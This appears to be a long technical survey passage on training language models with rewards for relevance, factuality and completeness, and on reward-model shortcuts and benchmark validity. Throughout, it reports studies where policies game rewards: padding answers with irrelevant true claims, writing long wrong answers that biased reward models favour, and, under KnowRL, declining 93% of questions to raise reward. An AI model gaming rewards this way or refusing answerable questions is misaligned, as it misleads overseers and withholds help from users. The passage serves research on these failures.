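A complete answer to the question about Canada's prime minister in 1920 gives two names. The answer "Arthur Meighen" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. An answer that gives both names and two details of their later careers has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/2. Adding material never lowers recall, but unnecessary material lowers precision. During training, the relevance score rose for about 250 steps and then fell, while completeness fell and then rose.

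In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance when the reward came from a rubric. They point out that a reward for covering the listed points measures mainly recall. On one set of medical questions, a policy trained this way beat its starting policy in only 10.6% of comparisons. When they added a precision term that requires each part of the answer to be necessary and correct, the win rate rose to 68.0%, with shorter answers and similar coverage.

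Changing one weight was enough to move Wu and colleagues' policy between these extremes. They kept the factuality and completeness weights fixed and varied only the relevance weight:

| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

Factuality and completeness rise together here, whereas in the example of the ten facts, leaving out the doubtful ones made an answer more factual but less complete. The difference is that the QA-FEEDBACK policy can copy sentences from passages, which a policy that answers from memory cannot do. Each copied sentence is almost certain to count as factual and may also supply missing information.

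### Rewarding facts recalled from memory

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained policies without passages. In place of a trained factuality model they used an automated checker, VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and looks for support on the web. If $F$ of an answer's $T$ claims have support, its factual precision is $F/T$. (Factuality researchers often call this simply "precision", although it measures truth and not relevance.)

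As in the example of the ten facts, rewarding factual precision alone favours answers that say little. If the number of correct claims is also rewarded, a policy can still earn reward for claims that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, a policy was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

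The team's reward therefore has three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}\big[y \succ y_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

The first part of the reward is for factual precision and the second is for detail. The third gives $\mu$ if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and is meant to keep answers relevant and useful. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1 instead. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different versions of this reward and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

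| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

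In the second row of results, the number of supported claims rose instead of shrinking as expected, probably because of the 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With it, one correct claim earns only 1/2, while nine correct claims earn 9/10. Relevance fell, and it fell further when the team added the detail term, even though factual precision and the number of supported claims both rose. Choosing a policy by those two columns alone would have meant picking the one with the lowest win rate. For its main model, the team dropped the detail term and kept precision and relevance.

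Answers do shrink when the reward for factuality is all-or-nothing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, gave a reward of 1 if every sentence in the answer had support and 0 otherwise. They measured completeness as coverage of a list of key points for each question. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

| Reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Coverage | Claims per answer |
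|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| 0.5 support + 0.4 coverage + 0.1 relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

The combined reward improved on the original model in both respects, and did the same with a second model. But the first column makes longer answers look less reliable than they are, because it counts an answer as supported only if every claim in it is. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with 12 claims is fully supported 54% of the time and one with 36 claims 16% of the time. Wang and colleagues report that the support for individual claims changed much less than the all-or-nothing score.

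Rewards for short factual answers can favour refusal in the same way. KnowRL, for example, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. If the policy's probability of being right is $p$, the average reward for attempting an answer is $3p - 1$, so declining gives a higher average reward whenever $p$ is below 2/3. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested the published KnowRL model on 500 hard questions in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* After training, its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the share of questions it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

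The same team retrained KnowRL, Chen and colleagues' method and three other methods on a single base model. None clearly beat the untrained model, with two exceptions: one policy that gave one-word answers, and Chen and colleagues' method, which showed a very small gain after irrelevant claims were removed. That method's reward also rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, and 36% of its biographies contained such claims.

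These results challenge *Learning to Reason for Factuality* less than they may seem to. For cost reasons, Amatya and colleagues ran only 11% of the original training steps and updated a small set of added weights instead of the full model. They say that the run tests a tenth of the training budget rather than the method. The 36% is also at the low end for the methods that produced long answers, which ranged up to 46%, so the irrelevant claims may come more from the base model than from this reward. The rerun does raise doubts about the relevance term, which made no measurable difference in the shortened training. With full training, Chen and colleagues found that the term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, but their study had no human raters, so the case for it depends on GPT-4o's judgement.

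### Adding the rewards together

Summing several rewards can also lose information. Many recent projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. GRPO takes each answer's total reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the policy towards that answer.

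*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding two rewards before standardising them can erase the difference between an answer that earns one reward and an answer that earns both. Suppose the policy writes two answers, and each is given yes-or-no rewards for factuality and completeness. The worse answer earns 0, and the better one earns a total of 1 if it passes one test or 2 if it passes both. GRPO gives the better answer an advantage of 0.71 in either case, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. The paper's alternative standardises each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives 0.71 for passing one test and 1.41 for passing both. In training a small model to call software tools, this raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%.

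Neither method resolves a conflict between the two qualities, because equal weights still produce a tie. The developer has to decide which matters more, and changing the weights may not be enough to enforce that decision. Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with separate rewards for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. On one competition benchmark, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

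Wang and colleagues advise against applying the same rule to long answers by rewarding completeness only if the answer is factual. When they made the coverage reward conditional on full support, the policy did poorly on tasks unlike those in training, much as it did when trained on support alone. A mathematics problem has one final answer to check, whereas a long answer may contain dozens of sentences, and under this rule a single unsupported sentence cancels all the credit for coverage. Their simple weighted sum still gives such an answer partial credit.

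Other work changes when or where each reward applies. *SAW* (2026) adjusts the rewards' weights during training, because some rewards reach their maximum long before others. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) revive the idea of attaching each reward to the text it concerns, but without annotators. For each reward, the policy processes its own answer twice, with and without the information that the automatic checker uses, and the tokens whose predictions change most receive most of the reward. They tested this on database queries, tool calls and instructions with several constraints, all of which a program can check. It is less clear how well it would work for completeness, where the fault is something missing from the answer.

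### Who sets the weights

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the weights. Wu and colleagues fixed the factuality weight at 0.5, tried values from 0 to 0.5 for the other two, and chose a combination that let all three rewards rise during training. This is a sensible way to get a balanced policy, but it doesn't show that users want this balance. The weights are also hard to interpret. With weights of 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for factuality, relevance can still count for more in a sentence with two clauses, because that sentence gets two relevance scores and only one factuality score. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a review of training methods, notes that any weighted sum of rewards needs manual tuning and may push the policy in conflicting directions.

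One alternative is to train a range of policies and let people choose among them. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extended direct preference optimisation to several rewards. Each choice of weights requires only one training run, which takes fairly little computing power. Using QA-FEEDBACK, they combined overall preference with relevance, factuality or completeness. The aim is a Pareto front, a set of policies in which none can improve on one reward without doing worse on another. According to the paper, the method needs about a third of the computing power of reinforcement learning.

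*Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set the weights after training. Xie and colleagues used Wu and colleagues' reward models to train three policies, each with most of the weight on one quality and the rest split between the other two. They then average the policies' parameters in proportions calculated from the user's weights. For example, if each policy had a weight of 0.7 on its main quality and 0.15 on each of the others, a user who wanted weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would get a mixture of about 64%, 27% and 9%. This gave better trade-offs than mixing policies each trained on a single reward, as measured by the reward models and GPT-4. Xie and colleagues did not test the method with people.

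Letting users decide is appealing because a student may want background that a busy doctor doesn't. But users would need to know what each setting does, and the names of the rewards can mislead them, since someone who asks for more relevant answers may also get more factual errors. When Wu and colleagues raised the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 and left the factuality weight unchanged, the share of sentences judged free of factual errors fell from 82% to 76%.

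## Reward models that choose the right answer for the wrong reason

Training separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness helps only if each model has learned the quality it is supposed to score. A reward model learns whatever predicts the labels, including features that merely accompany quality, such as length, bulleted lists and a confident tone. Researchers call these features *shortcuts*.

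Suppose that in 80 of 100 test pairs the better answer is also the longer one. One reward model judges content and gets 90% of pairs right, whichever answer is longer. Another relies mostly on length, so it gets all 80 of those pairs right but only half of the other 20. Both score 90% overall. Adding pairs from the same source wouldn't separate their scores, because the new pairs would contain the same mix. On the 20 pairs in which the better answer is shorter, however, the first model scores 90% and the second 50%. The answers a policy writes during training don't have to follow the test set's mix, so a policy trained with the second model can learn to write long, wrong answers.

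### How much accuracy length can supply

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured how well length alone predicts the labels in three preference datasets. They also trained reward models on each dataset, both in full and after discarding pairs until the preferred answer was shorter as often as it was longer.

| Dataset | Always choose the longer answer | Reward model | Reward model, length-balanced data |
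|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (questions answered with web sources) | 55.7% | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | 59.6% | 70% | 61.9% |
| RLCD (generated dialogue) | 63.1% | 80% | 73.1% |

On WebGPT, balancing the data by length left the reward model barely better than guessing. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from having fewer training pairs, but much of the original accuracy probably came from length.

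The trained policies also relied on length. On WebGPT, reinforcement learning lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded the policy for approaching a target length. The resulting policy beat the starting policy in 56% of comparisons, and the policy trained with the real reward model beat it in 58%.

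The language models that simulated human annotators in these comparisons may also favour long answers, but length alone doesn't explain their choices. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy won only 48% of comparisons, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's (141 tokens against 118). The team guesses that the KL penalty discouraged padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to write longer answers. If so, rewarding length can make answers somewhat more complete.

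Removing the length shortcut had mixed effects. On Stack Exchange, the policy trained with the length-balanced reward model beat the standard one in 57% of comparisons and wrote answers a little over half as long. On RLCD, it won only 44%.

### Varying style and substance separately

A test set can expose a reward model's shortcuts if its makers control for them. In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), one reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a sentence explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong, but the score fell only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66.

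For most of the benchmark, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answers, so a reward model couldn't pick the winner by recognising a stronger author. In the chat portion, the team got GPT-4o to insert factual errors into correct answers, and people checked the results. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Number these 1 to 3, and let $A_{ij}$ be the accuracy when the correct answer has style $i$ and the wrong one has style $j$. The benchmark averages the nine combinations in three groups:

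$$\text{easy} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i>j} A_{ij}, \qquad \text{normal} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i} A_{ii}, \qquad \text{hard} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i<j} A_{ij}$$

The best of nearly 40 reward models had an overall accuracy of 70.1%. It scored 89.0% on easy comparisons and 74.7% on normal ones, but only 46.6% on hard ones, where the wrong answer was longer or better formatted. That is worse than chance. On hard mathematics comparisons it scored 28.4%.

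Hard accuracy measures more than resistance to style, though. In the chat portion, concise answers average 40 tokens and formatted wrong answers average 489, so the concise answers must leave a lot out. A reward model that prefers the long answer may be giving too much weight to completeness and too little to factuality, which is also a fault, but a different one from favoring style.

Liu and colleagues also compared four reward models' benchmark scores with the performance of the policies trained with them. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for the older RewardBench, but four reward models are too few to show that either correlation differs reliably from zero.

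Scores have risen a lot since then, and a judge from early 2026 reached 87.1% overall. Newer tests cover more shortcuts. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a test with separate subsets for shortcuts such as assertiveness, appeals to authority and flattery. It also adds real comparisons in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer.

### Shortcuts in newer reward models

Developers have tried to remove length bias from their training data, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most close to the best available, on school mathematics problems. They paired wrong answers with correct ones in two versions, a normal one of about 170 words and a padded one of about 480. An older reward model gave padded answers higher scores. Several newer ones gave them lower scores, sometimes low enough that a short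 wrong answer beat a long correct one.

Confident wording is a more serious problem for factuality. When the correct answer opened with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one, much as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers overlooked errors in assertive text. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models chose it on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right.

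Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length, hedging and answer order by subtracting a direction from each reward model's internal representation. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%, so the correction did little harm, but this also means that the benchmark score hardly depended on the biases. The same technique failed for the bias towards agreeing with the user, because it also reduced agreement when the user was right.

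Some features that look like reward model shortcuts are ones people also like. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs that differed in list formatting, because people liked the lists too. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half of the pairs for each. Vague answers make many broad claims instead of a few specific ones, so they can look complete while telling the reader very little.

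These features are correlated, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a bias towards one can redirect training towards another. A developer who penalises length may therefore get answers that sound more confident instead of better ones.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

Testing for known shortcuts won't find the ones nobody has thought of. When a judge writes out its reasons, researchers can also look for shortcuts by reading them. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such judges: Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose open model, and RRM-32B, a larger model trained specifically to compare answers. Their accuracies were 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE-Preference, the human comparisons published by Frick and colleagues. These scores give a developer almost no basis for choosing between the two.

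The team then used each judge to train the same starting policy, Qwen3-8B. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with one from a fixed reference model, and the policy received +1 for a win and −1 otherwise. The reward climbed steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general ability improved with Qwen3-14B as judge but collapsed with RRM-32B. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the policy received −1 for any answer more than 40% to 60% longer than the reference answer.

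Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to *spurious correctness*, which means reaching the right verdict for an unsound reason. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer offers sympathy and advice, and the other is a lecture about the amygdala. The judge correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but its reason is that the answer has a bulleted list.

To measure this, they needed a reference explanation for each pair. For HelpSteer3, Gemini-3-Pro merged the comments of the human annotators into one explanation. The other two benchmarks have no comments, so the team told Gemini-3-Pro which answer had won and asked it to explain why. Gemini-3-Pro then checked whether each judge's explanation named the decisive factors in the reference explanation. Let $l_i$ be the correct label for pair $i$, $\hat{l}_i$ the judge's verdict, and $v_i$ equal 1 if the explanation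 passes the check and 0 if it fails. Then

$$\text{spurious correctness} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{l}_i = l_i \wedge v_i = 0]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{l}_i = l_i]}, \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{l}_i = l_i \wedge v_i = 1]$$

Spurious correctness is a share of the correct verdicts and fidelity is a share of all pairs, so fidelity equals accuracy multiplied by one minus spurious correctness. For RRM-32B on HelpSteer3, fidelity is 0.747 × 0.41, or about 31%.

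| Benchmark | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness, RRM-32B | Fidelity, Qwen3-14B | Fidelity, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% | 44.5% | 30.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% | 70.2% | 56.0% |
| PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% | 41.1% | 24.5% |

RRM-32B gave the wrong reason for more than half of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. Its score on RM-Bench, a benchmark that controls for style, might also have indicated a problem. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that RRM-32B scored 73.1% on RM-Bench, the lowest of seven published generative reward models. The other six scored between 81.5% and 86.2%.

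### Training a judge on its reasons

The usual way to train a judge is to reward it whenever its verdict matches the label. R-Align rewards it only if its explanation also matches the reference. Lai and colleagues trained judges of two sizes with each method, then used each judge to train a policy. The first three columns below show results on HelpSteer3, and the last shows each policy's average score over eight tests. The starting policy averaged 53.9.

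| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B as released | 72.9% | 45.8% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 44.6% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B as released | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

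Training the larger judge on verdicts alone made its verdicts more accurate but its reasons worse. Training it on reasons as well improved both, and policies trained with such judges scored about two points higher than those trained with verdict-only judges. Nearly all of the improvement over the starting policy came on open-ended tests of general ability. With the best judge, the score on one such test, Arena-Hard v2, rose from 26.5 to 60.2, while the score on graduate-level science questions went from 60.9 to 60.3. None of the eight tests measures whether a long answer is factual or complete, so the results support the claim that better reasons train a better policy, but not yet that they train a more factual one.

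### How well fidelity predicts the policy

Across the policies, Lai and colleagues report much higher correlations with fidelity than with accuracy. But there are only seven policies, all with the same starting point, and one of them, the RRM-32B policy, collapsed. That one extreme case can dominate the correlations, so the table also gives them for the other six policies, recomputed from the published scores.

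| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still does better on every benchmark, but accuracy is a fair guide within this one family of judges. It fails badly on the judge from outside the family, which matters a lot in practice because developers usually compare reward models with different origins.

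In a small counterexample, training Qwen3-14B on verdicts lowered its fidelity on all three benchmarks, but the policy trained with it scored 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 from the untrained judge. The gap is probably too small to mean much. Still, most of the evidence that fidelity matters comes from the two judges that R-Align trained and the one that failed.

### Whose reasons count as right

Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations and also graded the judges against them. This favors judges that reason like Gemini-3-Pro, especially Gemini-3-Pro itself. On PPE-Preference, Gemini-3-Pro was less accurate than Qwen3-14B (62.7% vs. 65.2%) but had higher fidelity (61.6% vs. 41.1%).

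Telling Gemini-3-Pro which answer won creates a further problem. It must justify the label even if the label is wrong or the annotator chose the answer for its formatting, and its instructions allow it to fall back on minor factors such as tone. A judge that gives a sound reason can then fail the check. Lai and colleagues reply that other strong models, including GPT-5, also have low rates of spurious correctness, so the reasons must be fairly objective. This is somewhat reassuring, but strong models might also tend to explain choices in similar ways. The team's human check covered 53 explanations, all from HelpSteer3, and tested the grading rather than the reference explanations.

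The Qwen team's study provides better support because its reference reasons are closer to what people wrote. Wang and colleagues split the annotators' comments in HelpSteer3 into separate reasons and measured what share of them each judge also gave. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 identified one answer as over the limit. The smaller o3-mini chose the same winner, partly because the winning answer described itself as "Under 100 Characters". The two models had similar accuracy overall, but o3-mini gave only about half as many of the human reasons as o3. Even the best judges gave only about 40% of them. Two different language models, used to match the judges' reasons to the human ones, produced almost identical scores, so the result is less likely to depend on which model did the matching.

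Training a judge on verdicts alone again made its reasons worse. The share that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues then trained one policy with this judge and another with a judge also trained on human reasons. The second policy scored 69.1% on creative writing, against 62.0% for the first. On hard prompts it scored 21.2% against 19.1%, but the margins of error overlap.

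*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) offers an explanation for this habit in judges. In mathematics, faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right answer because there are so many possible answers. A judge choosing between two answers has only two possible verdicts, so faulty reasoning often leads to the right verdict.

### Whether the stated reason caused the verdict

A judge may pick a winner because of its formatting and then write a plausible explanation about accuracy. Fidelity measures the explanation but doesn't measure whether the verdict depended on it. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the explanations, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

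This objection applies less to the policy results. In R-Align, the policy's reward depends on the judge's verdict and the length limit, not on the explanation. If training on reasons had only taught the judge to write better explanations for the same verdicts, the judge would not have trained a better policy.

Changing the answer and watching the score is a more direct test of cause. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, build this into the training of ordinary reward models, which give no reasons at all. Simple rules produce edited versions of the preferred answer, for example by stripping out Markdown, cutting repetition or toning down confident phrases. Let $m$ be the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one, and $m_k$ its lead after edit $k$ of $K$. The method computes a sensitivity $s$ and multiplies the pair's Bradley-Terry loss by a weight $w$:

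$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(|m - m_k| + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[m_k < 0]\Big), \qquad w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

Suppose the preferred answer leads by 0.8 points, and removing its bullet points cuts the lead to 0.3. If that is the only edit tested, the sensitivity is 0.5 and the pair counts half as much in training. If the edit reversed the order of the two answers, $\mu$ would add a further penalty. The reward model recomputes these weights as it learns, because it may not start relying on a shortcut until later in training. Fixing the weights before training worked less well than using no weights.

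On hard RM-Bench comparisons, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on easy comparisons hardly changed. The larger model's RewardBench 2 score rose only from 67.9% to 68.0%, another case where a change in shortcut use had little effect on an ordinary benchmark score. The improved models' accuracy is still close to chance when style favours the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy with either model, so it is unknown whether the method improves the answers a policy gives.

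### Deciding which differences matter

Judges can also sort the differences between two answers before choosing. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, train a judge to list the differences and label each one material or immaterial. It then turns the material ones into criteria, grades both answers on them, and gives a verdict. Length and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the user asked for them. The training reward is the product

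$$R = R_{\text{out}} \times R_{\text{align}}$$

where $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{align}}$ measures how much of the reference evidence the judge found. To stop the judge from listing every difference it can think of, the method counts only as many claims as the reference contains, and each claim can match only one item.

Training the same judge on verdicts alone raised its RewardBench score from 84.2% to 85.4%, but its RM-Bench score fell from 73.5% to 71.8% and spurious correctness rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. A developer who checked only RewardBench would have concluded that the judge had improved. Training with the full reward raised the RewardBench score to 86.1% and the RM-Bench score to 76.1%, and reduced spurious correctness to 5.1%.

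Chen and colleagues also used the judge's choices to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation. The table shows the trained model's win rates against a fixed opponent on two tests of general helpfulness, with results for Skywork-RM, a conventional reward model, for comparison.

| Policy | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.3% | 33.5% | 36.2% |
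| Trained with Skywork-RM | 55.1% | 44.8% | 41.5% |
| Trained with RIGHTDIFF | 56.4% | 47.1% | 42.5% |

The policy improved by 13.6 points on AlpacaEval but by only 6.3 after the adjustment for length, so longer answers probably account for some of the gain. It beat the Skywork-RM policy by one to two points. The team didn't train a policy with the verdict-only judge, which would have shown whether the better reasons were responsible.

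The definition of a material difference covers factual correctness, valid reasoning and the user's explicit requirements, but doesn't mention completeness. For the question about Canada's prime minister in 1920, such a judge could therefore treat it as immaterial that the answer "Arthur Meighen" leaves out Borden, and so not teach a model to include him.

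## How well benchmark accuracy predicts the trained policy

Developers can download dozens of reward models and compare their accuracy on public benchmarks. Testing whether the most accurate one is the best choice requires training policies or selecting answers with many reward models, then comparing the results with the models' accuracies. Only a few teams have done this, and their findings are mixed.

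### Ten reward models with different amounts of noise

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* trained ten reward models from the same language model and the same set of about 105,000 preference pairs. The models differed only in the share of labels flipped at random before training. Each model served in turn as the reference reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. Accuracy here is how often the proxy orders two answers from RewardBench the same way as the reference.

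The researchers used each reward model to improve the answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They did this once by picking the best of 1,280 answers and once with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, without a KL penalty. They measured success with the *normalised drop ratio*:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average reference reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ is the policy optimised with the proxy, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised with the reference. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better. If the three policies average 1.0, 2.5 and 3.0 respectively, the ratio is 0.75, so optimising with the proxy achieved three quarters of the gain from optimising with the reference.

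To compare accuracy with this ratio, they used Spearman's correlation, which measures how similar two rankings are:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, and $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s two ranks. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.753 for best-of-n sampling and 0.610 for PPO. The researchers also report Kendall's correlation, which is easier to interpret. It implies that when two proxies differed in accuracy, the more accurate one also gave the better result about 83% of the time with best-of-n sampling and 73% with PPO, compared with 50% for guessing.

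The conditions favoured accuracy as a predictor. Randomly flipped labels make a reward model noisier without introducing a systematic fault such as a bias towards long answers. The researchers also measured accuracy on the same prompts they used for optimisation. When they varied the amount of training data instead of the noise, accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well, possibly because the resulting reward models were so similar.

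The PPO correlation is also unstable. Running PPO again with the same reward models and no penalty gave a correlation of 0.484. A KL penalty of 0.05 raised it to 0.669, and a penalty of 0.1 gave 0.627. Yet the policy trained with the most accurate reward model tended to rank lower as the penalty grew, so a higher overall correlation did not make it easier to predict which policy would be best.

The researchers then changed the test pairs to see what would make accuracy a better predictor of results. With best-of-n sampling, accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics, compared with 0.29 for accuracy on ordinary chat. With PPO, the correlation between accuracy and results on mathematics was 0.15. The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompts influence each other during PPO, since all of them change the same policy. Accuracy also predicted PPO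 results steadily less well as more of the test prompts were replaced with reworded ones.

Taking the test answers from the policy itself raised the correlation from 0.610 to 0.648 for PPO but lowered it from 0.753 to 0.644 for best-of-n sampling. These changes are smaller than one might expect from Razin and colleagues' warning about answers from other models. The quality of the answers mattered more. For PPO, the most informative pairs combined a very good answer with a middling one, probably because the policy soon stops writing poor answers. For best-of-n sampling, they combined a middling answer with a poor one.

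Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation by 0.02 to 0.03, which is less than the variation between test sets. With a fixed labelling budget, extra answers per prompt helped with best-of-n sampling but did not clearly help with PPO.

### Predicting real users' votes

These experiments used another reward model as a substitute for true quality. Frick and colleagues instead used human votes to judge policies trained with nine published reward models. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. The first is the set of 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with votes from 6,120 people. The second contains 2,555 prompts from tests of mathematics, programming, science, general knowledge and following instructions. For each prompt, one of four language models wrote 32 answers, and a program checked which were correct.

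The team computed a dozen measures from these data. The measures included accuracy, how well a reward model ranked the 20 language models in the Arena data, whether it was overconfident, and how often it found a correct answer as the number of candidate answers grew.

The team trained the policies with DPO. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

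This is the Bradley-Terry loss, but instead of a reward model's output, each answer's score is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reward model ranks only answers written before training, not those the policy writes later, so the experiment resembles best-of-n sampling more than reinforcement learning.

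The team then turned the Chatbot Arena votes on the policies' answers into ratings. The untrained policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was rated 1178. The policy trained with Athene-RM-70B had the highest rating, 1216, and the one trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the largest of the nine reward models, had the lowest, 1172. A gap of 44 points means the higher-rated policy wins about 56% of votes against the lower-rated one. Four of the nine trained policies were rated slightly below the untrained one, although the margins of error overlap.

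Accuracy on the human comparisons was the best predictor of these ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. It did better than measures of how well a reward model ranks whole language models, some of which had almost no correlation with the ratings. Scores on the older RewardBench had a negative correlation. The team had picked popular reward models with high RewardBench scores, so this result applies to choosing among models that already score well on it. A low RewardBench score might still be a good reason to reject a reward model.

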